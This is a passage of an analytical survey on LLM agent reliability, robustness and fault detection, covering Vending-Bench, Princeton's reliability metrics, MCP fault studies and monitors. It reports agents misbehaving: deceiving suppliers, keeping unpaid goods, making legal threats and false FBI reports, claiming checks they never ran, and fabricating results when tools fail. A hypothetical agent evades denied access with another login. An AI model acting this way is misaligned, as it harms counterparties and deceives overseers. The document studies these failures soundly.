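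A test for acceleration would check whether, among runs still free of errors, the share making their first error grows from step to step. The paper reports only that the first error tends to come about a third of the way through, and a constant hazard rate would give the same average if roughly nine runs in ten failed.

The paper's results on the hidden chain are better evidence for acceleration, at least for some models:

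| Model | 2 links | 4 links | 8 links | 16 links | Expected at 16 if the rate seen at 8 were constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% | 76% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 7% | 13% | 33% | 2% |

Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B did far worse on 16 links than a constant error rate per link would predict. Harder steps in the longer tasks are an unlikely explanation, since each link requires the same operation, but a limit on turns in the harness could produce a similar drop. The small Qwen model did better than a constant rate would predict. The percentages appear to come from only 15 trials each, so the differences between the weaker scores mean little.

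The paper's projections for longer tasks are also hard to trust. It gives an average reliability of 0.61 per step and projects 42% success on tasks of 8 steps and 24% on tasks of 100. But compounding 0.61 per step gives about 2% success at 8 steps and practically zero at 100. The projections may be averages over separate curves for each model and task. If so, the easy combinations would account for most of the success at 100 steps. None of this settles the wider dispute over agents' hazard rates, and the paper's models are old or small by the standards of late 2026.

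### Vending-Bench and how runs derail

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests agents over months of simulated trading. The agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day to operate a vending machine. It has to find wholesalers, order goods by email, have a second agent stock the machine and collect the cash, and set prices that customers will pay. At each step it can read the last 30,000 tokens of its history, and it can keep unlimited notes. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages and stops early if the agent cannot pay the fee for ten days in a row.

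The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one human who tried the task. But it sold nothing in its worst run, and every model had runs that derailed.

The trigger was usually a delivery date in a supplier's email. The agent assumed the goods had arrived by the morning of that date, although they might come later in the day. When it told the second agent to stock the machine before they came, it received an error message. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem. Instead, in one run, Sonnet sent emergency messages to nonexistent executives, announced that the business had closed, and reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku sent a supplier legal threats with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. A few runs recovered. In one, Gemini 2.0 Flash produced useless messages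 for most of 800 turns before it checked the date on an old email and resumed sales.

These stories fit the idea that errors in the context cause further errors, but they don't establish it, since nobody reran the same business with the false statements removed. Backlund and Petersson checked whether the models derailed when their context filled up. For Sonnet, the 30,000-token history filled up after 51 simulated days on average, and sales stopped after 102. For Haiku, sales stopped after 8 days, long before its history was full. Across the averages for nine models, the correlation between the day the history filled up and the day sales stopped was only 0.17.

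That correlation depends heavily on one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25 but would not have filled its history until day 111. Without it, the correlation is 0.81. Even a high correlation wouldn't prove much, because an agent that uses few messages a day will both fill its history later and get further through the year. The long gap for Sonnet is better evidence against a simple link, but it doesn't rule out the limited history as a cause. Once the history is full, each new message pushes out an old one, and the agent may not need the lost information until weeks later.

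Agents have since become much better at staying in business. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a newer version of the test that lasts a simulated year, adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and refund demands, and scores the final bank balance. GPT-6 Astra leads the leaderboard in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* with an average of $15,515 (reported spread ± $1,074), and Claude Opus 5 has $11,182. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports averages of $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. According to Epoch AI, the test's designers estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000.

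A low balance could come from a derailed run or from a year of steady but mediocre trading. *AutoVend* (2026), a related test, notes more generally that final outcomes alone reveal little about why agents succeed or fail. The balance also includes money gained by cheating. Andon Labs found that all three of its newly tested models deceived suppliers, and that GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for.

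### What restarting, trimming and summarising lose

Restarting an agent with an empty context removes everything in the old context, both true and false. This would probably have been worth it for the Sonnet agent that had declared its business closed, because it still had $476 and could have looked up its stock. An agent with three orders in transit would lose more, since it might order the same goods again. A restart will not remove a false belief that the agent has saved in its notes, and lessons stored this way can do lasting damage.

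Trimming the oldest messages keeps the agent working but removes information by age, regardless of importance. The evidence that this helps is mixed. Trimming improved results on the running total. In the vending business, GPT-4o mini did worse with a history of 60,000 tokens than with 10,000, though each setting had only five runs. Mittal found the opposite on the three step-by-step tasks, where each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about a third with the full history and by half when the agent received only recent messages and a carried-over state.

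The tasks probably explain much of the difference. To keep a running total, a model needs only the previous total, which it can copy from the last turn. An agent tracking several account balances has more to carry forward, and it cannot recalculate a wrong balance without the earlier transactions.

Summarising can preserve an old but important fact, such as a supplier's account number, but it discards the evidence behind the facts it keeps. This makes a mistake harder to discover in a summary than in a full log. Serval's false count shows the danger, because the model kept relying on it even with the earlier records still in its context. A summary may also leave out a completed action, which the agent then repeats.

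The reminders that repaired the count came from outside the model's history. When the harness can obtain a value directly, such as a vending agent's cash or stock, it can put a fresh copy into the context and discard the old ones with little loss. But a supplier's promise to replace a damaged delivery exists only in an email, so the harness has to keep that email or rely on a summary of it.

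## Robustness: keeping performance when conditions change

Conditions rarely stay the same for an agent that runs for months. Websites change their layouts, tools stop responding for a minute or a week, and customers ask for the same thing in different words. A robust system keeps working through such changes. A claim of robustness is testable only if it specifies the function the system has to perform, the disturbances it has to withstand and how much performance it may lose.

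Let *P*(0) be the system's performance under normal conditions and *P*(*d*) its performance under a disturbance *d*. The system is robust to a set of disturbances *D*, with tolerated loss *L*, if

*P*(0) − *P*(*d*) ≤ *L* for every *d* in *D*

For example, an airline might require that its booking agent's success rate drop by no more than 2 percentage points while any one tool is out of service for up to a minute. The agent could meet this requirement and still fail badly in an hour-long outage. The condition applies to every disturbance in the set, because an average can hide a serious weakness. An agent that copes perfectly with nine kinds of fault and fails completely under a tenth loses only a tenth of its performance on average.

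### Reliability, resilience and stability

Reliability is how long a system works under stated conditions, while robustness is how well it keeps its performance when those conditions change. A server that runs for five years in a cooled room without a failure, then shuts down the day the cooling breaks, is reliable but not robust to heat. A field radio can be robust to heat and cold, working at any temperature from −30 to 50 °C, and still be unreliable because it breaks every month.

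Resilience is the ability to regain performance after losing it. A website that goes down in a power cut and comes back two minutes later is resilient, but it isn't robust to power cuts if no loss of performance is tolerated. The survey *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) likewise lists recoverability separately from robustness for systems that keep memory or act on the outside world.

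In control theory, which deals with steering systems such as aircraft and chemical plants, stability describes what happens after something displaces a system from an equilibrium, a state it would otherwise stay in. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov gave the standard definition in 1892. Let *x*(*t*) be the state at time *t* and *x*\* the equilibrium. The equilibrium is stable if, for every distance *ε* > 0, there is a distance *δ* > 0 such that

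|*x*(0) − *x*\*| < *δ* implies |*x*(*t*) − *x*\*| < *ε* for all *t* ≥ 0

An equilibrium *x*\* is stable if, however tight a limit one sets, the state *x*(*t*) stays within it forever when it starts close enough to *x*\*. The state doesn't have to return to the equilibrium. A book that somebody slides a centimetre along a desk stays where it is, and that satisfies the definition. Asymptotic stability also requires *x*(*t*) to approach *x*\* over time from every starting point that is close enough.

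Lyapunov's definition covers a single displacement, after which the system follows the same rules as before. Robustness can also cover disturbances that continue, such as wind, and changes to the rules themselves, such as a new tool interface. A stable equilibrium is not necessarily a good one, since a server that has crashed may be in a very stable state. The term "stability" applies to language-model agents only by analogy, because there is no agreed way to measure the distance between two states of a context.

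### A ball in a valley

A ball resting at the bottom of a valley illustrates three properties that people often confuse: how little a given push moves it (resistance), how fast it rolls back, and the largest push it can take without going over the ridge into the next valley. Ecologists have used "resilience" for both the speed of return and the size of the largest push.

Improving one of these can make another worse. If the valley contains honey, a short push barely moves the ball, but the ball takes a long time to roll back. When friction is heavy, doubling it halves the distance a short push moves the ball and doubles the return time.

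The speed of return is also a poor guide to the largest push the ball can survive. Suppose the ball's position *x* changes at the rate −*x* + *x*³. The ridge is at 1, so the ball returns to zero if it starts at 0.9 but keeps moving away if it starts at 1.1. If the rate is −*x* + 100*x*³ instead, the ball returns just as fast from very small displacements, but the ridge is at 0.1. Zero is a stable equilibrium in Lyapunov's sense in both cases, and a test with tiny pushes would not distinguish them.

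Small disruptions could cause lasting failure for some of the agents in the simulated vending business, where one late delivery could stop a run from ever recovering. One Gemini run did eventually resume sales, but it recovered very slowly.

### Wrong plans and idle systems

A system can be robust in carrying out the wrong plan. Suppose an agent misreads a request to archive old customer records and starts deleting them. When the delete command times out, it tries again, and when the database denies access, it finds another login. The agent is very robust if its function is to carry out its plan, but if its function is to keep the records retrievable, it fails even under normal conditions. Its persistence makes the damage more certain, since a broken delete tool would have left the records in place. A robustness requirement should therefore describe the outcome people want.

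The opposite case is an agent that answers every request with an apology. Timeouts and rephrased instructions don't change its performance, so *P*(0) − *P*(*d*) is always zero and the agent satisfies the inequality above. A useful requirement also sets a minimum for performance under normal conditions, such as 90% of bookings completed correctly.

However, an agent that does nothing is robust if the function in question is avoiding unauthorised changes, even though it is useless for booking flights.

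### Twelve metrics for agents

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University (2026) turned ideas like these into measurements in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They use "reliability" more broadly than reliability engineers do, and divide it into four dimensions with twelve metrics in total. Each metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Metric | How it works |
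|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of a task's runs that succeed, averaged over tasks |
| | Mix of actions | Similarity between runs in how often each type of action occurs |
| | Order of actions | Similarity between runs in the sequence of actions |
| | Resources | How little cost, time and similar quantities vary between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with injected faults divided by normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1 |
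| | Environment | The same ratio with changed data formats and tool interfaces |
| | Prompt | The same ratio with rephrased instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | How closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | How often a success has a higher confidence rating than a failure |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the mean squared gap between confidence and result |
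| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity, counting only tasks with a violation |

The final version covers 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026, up from 14 in the preprint. The researchers used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA questions can require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning, and the researchers used only the 165 in the validation set. In τ-bench, the agent serves simulated airline customers and can change bookings or issue refunds. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier check had found errors in the other 24.

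The researchers ran each task five times, with the setting that controls random word choice at zero wherever the model allowed it. To test robustness, they injected faults into tool calls with a probability of 0.2, renamed data fields, changed date formats, and had GPT-4o write five new versions of each instruction with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. Each agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing, and a language model checked for rule violations.

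The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety because an average could hide a rare catastrophe. Their separate safety score could also hide one, though to a lesser extent, because the most severe violation counts only four times as much as the mildest.

### How small the gains in reliability are

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of rapid progress in capability. Gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. On Princeton University's public dashboard of these results, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. These were the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models on the tracker in late November 2026, when it had no results for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

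This is partly because the components of the score behave differently. Calibration has improved noticeably, but small models are often at least as consistent as large ones. The researchers suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more from run to run. Robustness was already close to its maximum for many models, so this third of the score has little room to rise.

How large the gains look also depends on the scale. On the tracker, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability has a seemingly much narrower range of 0.69 to 0.87. The two have a correlation of about 0.92 across the 15 agents, so more accurate agents are nearly always more reliable by this measure. Predictability accounts for more than three quarters of the gap between the highest and lowest reliability scores. Accuracy is a percentage and overall reliability is an index built from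 several ratios and averages, so comparing their growth rates doesn't establish that one lags behind the other. The finding that agents often succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next doesn't depend on that comparison.

The preprint understated the agents' consistency because an error in its formula gave an outcome score of 0 to every task whose five runs did not all agree. Under the corrected formula, a task with four successes in five runs scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36. The group also found that agents could reach GAIA's answers through a file in their working directory or copies on the web, and closed both routes for the final version.

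### Broken tools and reworded requests

Twelve of the 15 agents on Princeton University's tracker score at least 0.95 for fault robustness, but only two do so for rephrased instructions, where scores range from 0.76 to 0.96. A score of 0.90 for rephrased instructions means that an agent with 80% accuracy on the original wording drops to 72% on the new versions. Rabanser and colleagues call the gap between the two kinds of robustness counterintuitive, since the agents seem to handle technical failures better than changes in wording.

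The fault test was much gentler than a probability of 0.2 suggests. In the published pseudocode, after the software injects a fault, it retries the call itself up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. All three retries fail in only 10.5% of cases, so a fault reaches the agent on about 2% of calls. In about 65% of runs with 20 tool calls, the agent would see no fault. Nine in ten of the faults are also explicit errors, such as a timeout or a message that the server is busy, and a new attempt by the agent will nearly always work. The high scores show that agents can handle an occasional, clearly labelled fault. The researchers say their tests cover only some of the disturbances that agents meet in practice.

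The prompt test has the opposite problem, since a reworded prompt may not be equivalent to the original. One GAIA-style task is to find the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. In one published rewording, the user mentions France and asks for the population of Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the country or its capital. Other rewordings could lose a detail and make a task harder. Still, real customers write in fragments with typos, and a performance loss of a tenth or more would matter to them.

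### How a poor agent can score 1

The agent with the lowest accuracy on the tracker, 16.7%, has a fault robustness of 1.00, while another agent with 79.0% accuracy scores 0.95. If these ratios applied directly to overall accuracy, the first agent would complete about 17% of tasks under faults and the second about 75%, so the robustness score alone is a poor basis for choosing between them.

This is a less extreme version of the idle agent described earlier. Rabanser and colleagues divide by normal accuracy to remove differences in capability, so that the score measures how much of its own performance each agent keeps. A weak agent may well keep all of it, especially if it succeeds only on easy tasks that need few tool calls. Similarly, an agent that fails a task every time scores 1 for consistency on that task.

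Dividing also makes the same loss look worse when the starting accuracy is lower. A drop from 90% to 80% gives a ratio of 0.89, while a drop from 20% to 10% gives 0.50, although both agents lose ten successes in every hundred tasks. Capping the ratio at 1 also biases it slightly downward, because chance variation in accuracy can lower the score but cannot raise it above 1. Reporting both accuracies beside the ratio would solve most of these problems.

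### A smaller test with similar results

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) also tested agents with reworded tasks and injected faults. The benchmark has 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, and a program checks the final state of each. Gupta ran every task twice per setting with Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, both now old. Synonyms, distracting details and corrections in the middle of the request lowered Gemini's success rate from 96.9% to 88.1%.

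In a separate comparison of fault types, agents succeeded in 98.75% of runs with timeouts, 97.5% with incomplete responses and 93.75% with rate limits, where a service refuses requests that come too fast. Each figure comes from 80 runs, so timeouts and rate limits differ by only four failures. With a mixture of faults, the success rate was 96.25%, less than a percentage point below normal. Elsewhere in the paper, Gupta reports that the same intensity of faults lowered the success rate by 7.5 to 10 percentage points, which is hard to reconcile with this result.

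Gupta also compared two harness designs. A simple loop of reasoning and acting recovered from 38 of 47 faults, and a version that added written reflection on failures recovered from 35 of 52. The difference may be due to chance. The claim that single-run tests overestimate reliability by 20–40% has even less support, because the success rate was still 84% under the paper's worst combination of rewording and faults.

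### When the tool stays broken

Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) give a much harsher picture in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The researchers collected problem reports and proposed code changes from 1,774 public repositories of MCP tool code and used GPT-4o to classify 57,240 discussion threads. Two researchers independently labelled 117 of the threads to check the method, and they agreed closely with each other.

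Of the 13,824 usable failures, 91.3% were permanent, recurring on every call until somebody fixed them. Another 8.0% came and went, and 0.75% were brief and resolved themselves. Explicit errors made up 71.2% of the failures. In 19.1%, the tool returned wrong or unusable content without an error message, and in the remaining 9.7%, it responded late or not at all.

Iannillo and colleagues then injected faults in these proportions into 25 tasks. They used three harnesses and two open models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, and ran each combination three times. A language model scored the answers out of 10, and runs that never finished got zero. The average score for task completion fell from 8.08 to 3.23. Between 88% and 97% of runs still finished, depending on the model and harness, so an operator who watched only for crashes would have missed most of the damage.

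The loss varied greatly between tasks, with scores falling by 97% on a task that depended on live data about games but by only 19% on one about unit conversion. In one of the conversion runs, the agent ignored its tools, did every calculation from memory and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task. Whether that counts as robust depends on whether the user needed only the right numbers or needed them to come from the tool. An agent that makes no tool calls also cannot encounter a tool fault. No fault occurred in 55 of the 450 runs with fault injection switched on, and excluding these raises the average loss from 60% to 67%.

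The paper's subtitle, *Scale Does Not Purchase Fault Tolerance*, is stronger than its evidence, which comes from only two models in the same family, both limited to a context of 16,000 tokens. The researchers measured robustness, which they call resilience, as the share of its normal score that each model kept under faults. They found almost no difference between the models, but the 95% interval ran from −0.39 to 0.37, so either could have a sizeable advantage. The larger model finished 91.1% of its runs under faults and the smaller one 95.6%, but about half of that gap was also present without faults. When the larger model did finish, its answers scored somewhat higher.

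The harness may matter more. Agents built with LangChain lost less performance than those built with the other two harnesses, but one of those two made many more calls and encountered 8.6 faults per run, compared with 2.3 for LangChain. The researchers treat this result as suggestive too.

### Why persistence changes the result

Retrying works well against the Princeton faults but hardly at all against permanent ones. Suppose a call fails with a probability of 20%. If each attempt is independent, the chance that three attempts all fail is only 0.8%. If the cause is permanent, that chance is still 20%, and the agent has to find another tool or another source for the same information.

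When the only service with the required data is permanently down, an agent can at best explain what is missing, and its task-completion score will still fall. Part of the drop from 8.08 to 3.23 therefore probably reflects tasks that had become impossible. Silent faults are also difficult to handle, because an agent that receives a plausible but wrong number gets no error message to prompt a retry. They made up about a fifth of the faults in the MCP study and at most a tenth in the Princeton one.

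These differences could explain most of the contrast between the studies, but neither group tested its own agents with the other's faults. The studies also differ in models, tasks and scoring. Only 9 of the 1,905 faults that occurred in the MCP experiment were short-lived or intermittent, so it provides almost no evidence about the conditions the Princeton group tested.

The mixture of failures in real tools is probably somewhere between the two. People report tools that stay broken, but few report a timeout that went away on the second try. Iannillo and colleagues therefore describe their mixture as a stress test and warn that it reflects how often people report each kind of failure, not how often tools fail in use. The longer an agent runs, the more likely it is to meet a permanent fault. The Princeton runs had time limits of 5 or 10 minutes per task, whereas an agent that works for a year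 will almost certainly have some of its tools stop working for good.

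## Fault detection: noticing an error before it spreads

A broken tool does less damage if the agent finds out at once. Retries, spare parts and calls for help are useless until a person or program detects the problem. In the earlier example of two servers that share a job, the mean time until both were down was 5,150 hours if a technician learned of the first failure immediately. If that failure goes undetected for a day on average, each repair in effect takes 25 hours instead of one, and the mean drops to about 350 hours.

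A silent failure is harder to notice than a crash or an error message because its output looks normal. For example, a report that adds up only half of the year's sales has the same layout as a complete one.

Detectors can miss errors and raise false alarms, and false alarms become a serious problem when errors are rare. Suppose 1% of an agent's steps are wrong, and a check catches 90% of the wrong steps but also flags 5% of the correct ones. In 10,000 steps, the check raises 90 true alarms and 495 false ones. An operator who investigates every alarm will mostly find nothing wrong and may soon start ignoring them.

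### Watchdogs and heartbeats

A watchdog timer is a counter, often in separate hardware, that restarts the computer when it reaches zero. Working software regularly resets the counter, for example once a second. If the software freezes, the counter runs out and the computer restarts without anyone diagnosing the fault. Heartbeats do a similar job over a network. Each server sends a short message at fixed intervals, and a monitor flags any server whose messages stop as possibly failed.

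Both methods show only that some code is still running. A program may keep resetting its watchdog while the part that does the real work is stuck. The agent that renamed its own account would have passed any heartbeat test, because it produced a message on each of its 81 turns of waiting. The number of finished orders or completed subtasks is a better sign of health, and loop detectors for agents build on the same idea.

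A missing heartbeat is also ambiguous. The server may have crashed, it may be slow, or the network may have lost the message. If delays have no upper limit, waiting longer can't settle which, because a slow server that is about to reply looks the same as a crashed one. A longer timeout only makes wrong guesses rarer. Suppose a service's reply times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 seconds. A 30-second timeout wrongly gives up on 5% of healthy calls. A 60-second timeout cuts this to 0.25% but doubles the time it takes to detect a real crash. Choosing a timeout is harder for language models, because a reply can take a few seconds or many minutes depending on how much the model reasons first.

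A monitor can cause damage by wrongly concluding that an agent has failed. If it replaces an agent that was only slow, both agents may place the same order. Designers therefore try to make such mistakes harmless. For example, they can give each replacement a higher number than the agent it replaces and have the ordering system refuse commands that carry an old number.

### Checks on values and on the outside world

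A program can also check the data itself. It can reject a negative price or a date in the wrong century, and it can test invariants, which are conditions that must always hold. In double-entry bookkeeping, for example, total debits must equal total credits. These checks need so little computation that they can run at every step, but they miss errors that break none of the rules, such as a payment to the wrong supplier, which leaves the books balanced.

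Stored notes have the same weakness. A checksum, a short number computed from a file's contents, can reveal accidental changes to the file. But an item in an agent's memory can be intact and still be wrong, as Wang and colleagues point out, so a matching checksum doesn't show that a note is true.

Checks against the outside world can catch errors that are consistent with everything inside the system. For example, after sending a payment, an agent can check the account's transactions with the bank. But a payment that is still being processed may not appear, and an agent that trusts the check will pay twice. If the check uses the same broken tool as the original action, it may return the same wrong answer. Some facts, such as a promise made over the phone, leave no record to check.

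### Comparing separate programs

When no reference value exists, engineers can compute the answer twice and compare the results. The slat and flap controls of the Airbus A310 ran two separately written programs on different microprocessors, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs stayed too far apart. Swedish State Railways used two programs to control traffic around Gothenburg and switched the signals to red if the results differed. Two programs are enough to detect a disagreement, and a third allows a majority vote.

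Voting works very well if errors are independent. If each of three programs fails on 1 input in 100, a majority fails on only about 1 in 3,400. If all three always fail on the same inputs, a majority still fails on 1 in 100. When their wrong answers also match, comparing their outputs won't reveal the error.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. The programs' task was to decide whether radar echoes came from a threat that called for launching an interceptor missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran it on a million more and compared its 241 outputs per test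 with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 or so that independent failures would have produced. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Some of the shared mistakes came from gaps in the students' knowledge of mathematics. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a line when the angle between them is zero.

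Nearly all the published criticism came from Algirdas Avižienis, who co-wrote the dependability vocabulary introduced earlier, and his former students. They argued that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that a NASA-led group had since also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently, using 20 programs from a process much like the one the critics recommended. They also explained that different faults can make programs fail together if the same unusual input triggers them.

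Voting still reduced failures in the experiment by a factor of about 17. According to the reply, the average program failed on 0.07% of inputs and the average group of three on 0.004%. Based on the programs' individual failure rates, independent failures would have reduced the group's rate to about 0.0001%, an improvement by a factor of more than 600. An engineer who assumed independence would have overestimated the system's reliability by a factor of nearly 40. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing cannot justify an assumption of independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical systems need.

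### Coding agents make the same mistakes as each other

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with the original specification and 69 combinations of harness, model and programming language. Forty-eight of the programs passed the 200 tests. In the million further tests, two or more of these programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if they failed independently. Many programs had used the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them. The two circles differ when the points form a triangle with an obtuse angle.

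Ron and colleagues nevertheless call their result strong evidence for voting, because the mean number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. Much of this gain comes from one very bad program, which failed on 10,469 inputs and accounts for more than half of the single-program mean. Voting corrects for an outlier like that, but it does little about a shared bug, because two programs with the same bug outvote a correct third. Of all possible groups of three, 32% still failed on at least one input, and those groups failed on about 416 inputs on average.

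Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in a broader study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, which collected solutions to 224 programming problems from twelve models. Voting among five solutions raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five came from the same model, that share was 24%. Varying the prompts made almost no difference, and shared failures were more common on unusual inputs, where an independent check would be most valuable.

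### Language models as reviewers

Many agent designs use a second model, or a second copy of the same one, to review the first one's work. Copies are easy to add, but they help little if they all err in the same direction. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates and found that teams of 30 reduced error by a median of only 1% to 2% compared with a single agent.

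A copy of a model is also more likely to accept that model's mistakes than another model's. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images, without knowing which model had written each one. For every model, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. If a model accepts 20% of other models' wrong answers, these odds ratios mean it accepts 37% to 68% of its own. Judging in a fresh context did not remove the effect.

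Using a different model to check for errors helps, though perhaps less as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models failed in more distinctive ways on code, so the pattern may depend on the task.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, had models review 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. A weaker outside model did no better than the original.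 The records of the same-model reviews lack the raw output needed to check them.

### Evidence that failed agents did not use

A reviewer can catch an error only if something in the record or in the world reveals it. Wang and colleagues looked for such evidence in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, mostly on questions that require web research. A separate instance of the language model Claude read each run in full and recorded the earliest fault that contributed to the final failure.

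The median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run. In the larger of the two collections, the failure became visible two thirds of a run after the fault. In 40 runs, an agent made a wrong decision despite having adequate information, and in 25, an agent reported a fact, result or check that it had never obtained.

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), some message or observation contradicted the error before the run failed. In 60 of those 68 (88%), the evidence was in an agent's input and no agent acted on it. Usually no agent mentioned it, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. One agent whose job was to verify results noted that some gyms' distances were "simulated" and still reported those gyms as verified.

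An agent, tool or verifier flagged a deviation in 29 runs (31%). Some response followed in 34 runs, usually a retry or a new plan, but only four removed any of the faulty state and none removed all of it. A typical new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief that had led to the previous one, so the same problem recurred in another form.

The study includes only failed runs, so it leaves out any agent that noticed a mistake, repaired it and finished the task. This partly explains why it found no successful repairs, and it means the study can't show how often repairs work in general. The annotating model also read each run to the end, and contradictions are easier to spot with hindsight. No human has systematically checked the annotations. People had previously marked the decisive mistake in 88 runs, and the model's starting point was within one step of it in 59% of them, although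 the two labels have different definitions.

A plain text search, which doesn't depend on annotators' judgment, showed that a model provider's content filter had crashed the coordinating agent in 26 of 58 runs in one part of the collection. In 25 of those 26 runs, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The people who labelled these runs blamed a different agent in 21 cases. A simple rule that the final answer must come from an agent would have made this silent failure visible.

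### Invented results after tool failures

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), unlike Wang and colleagues, controlled which evidence the agents received. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, they broke tools on purpose, injecting nine types of fault in 2,100 runs. They gave four agents 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server, and every task had an alternative route to the answer. A language model compared each final answer with the known correct one.

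| Fault | Wrong or unsupported answer stated as fact | Reported failure or gave no result | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial result | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Network error | 13.9% | 27.8% | 58.3% |
| Login required | 13.2% | 53.4% | 33.3% |
| Program stopped with an error code | 11.1% | 33.3% | 55.6% |
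| Not found | 11.1% | 30.3% | 58.6% |
| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |
| All faults | 17.3% | 37.1% | 45.6% |

Partial results were by far the most dangerous tool failure. In one run, a tool returned half the rows of a table, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 across all rows when the true figure was $48,750. To check that the returned content was responsible, Kaynar and colleagues made the same calls fail at the same points and varied only what the tool returned. Agents stated false results in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data, and in 16.0% when it returned a message that the data was unavailable.

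The paper calls all these false results "fabrication", but they differ in kind. An agent that adds up half a table makes up only the claim that the table was complete. Some of the results may also be ordinary mistakes that the agent would have made with working tools. Still, a user who receives the wrong total cannot tell that anything failed.

The rate also varied between models, from 5.5% of runs for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave nearly as many correct answers as DeepSeek-V4 but more than three times as many false ones. Telling the agents to report when data was unavailable and never invent values lowered the overall rate from 17.3% to 13.7%, but it did not help with partial results. Removing the agents' written reasoning raised the overall rate to 25.6%.

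### What an independent monitor caught

Kaynar and colleagues then added a monitor, a stronger model that could send the agent corrections after an error message appeared. Before the agent submitted its answer, ordinary code also checked whether the figures appeared in the tool outputs and recalculated totals and averages from the rows the agent had retrieved. If a check failed, the agent could revise its answer once.

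With the monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% and false ones fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. The code was important, because an early version that only asked a model whether an answer was fabricated rejected almost as many correct answers as wrong ones. The experiment doesn't show how much independence helped, since the monitor was also a stronger model than any of the agents and gave them a second attempt.

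On partial results, the monitor lowered the rate of false answers only from 38.3% to 32.1%. A shortened table produces no error message, so the monitor never intervened in 224 of 324 such runs. The final check did not help much either, because when the agent received only half the rows, its sum was correct for those rows.

### Missing evidence or failure to use it

The experiments on broken tools and the study of failed runs seem to give opposite answers because they mostly concern different errors. Later observations often contradict an agent's bad plan or false assumption, but when a tool silently drops half the data, its output may show no sign of the loss.

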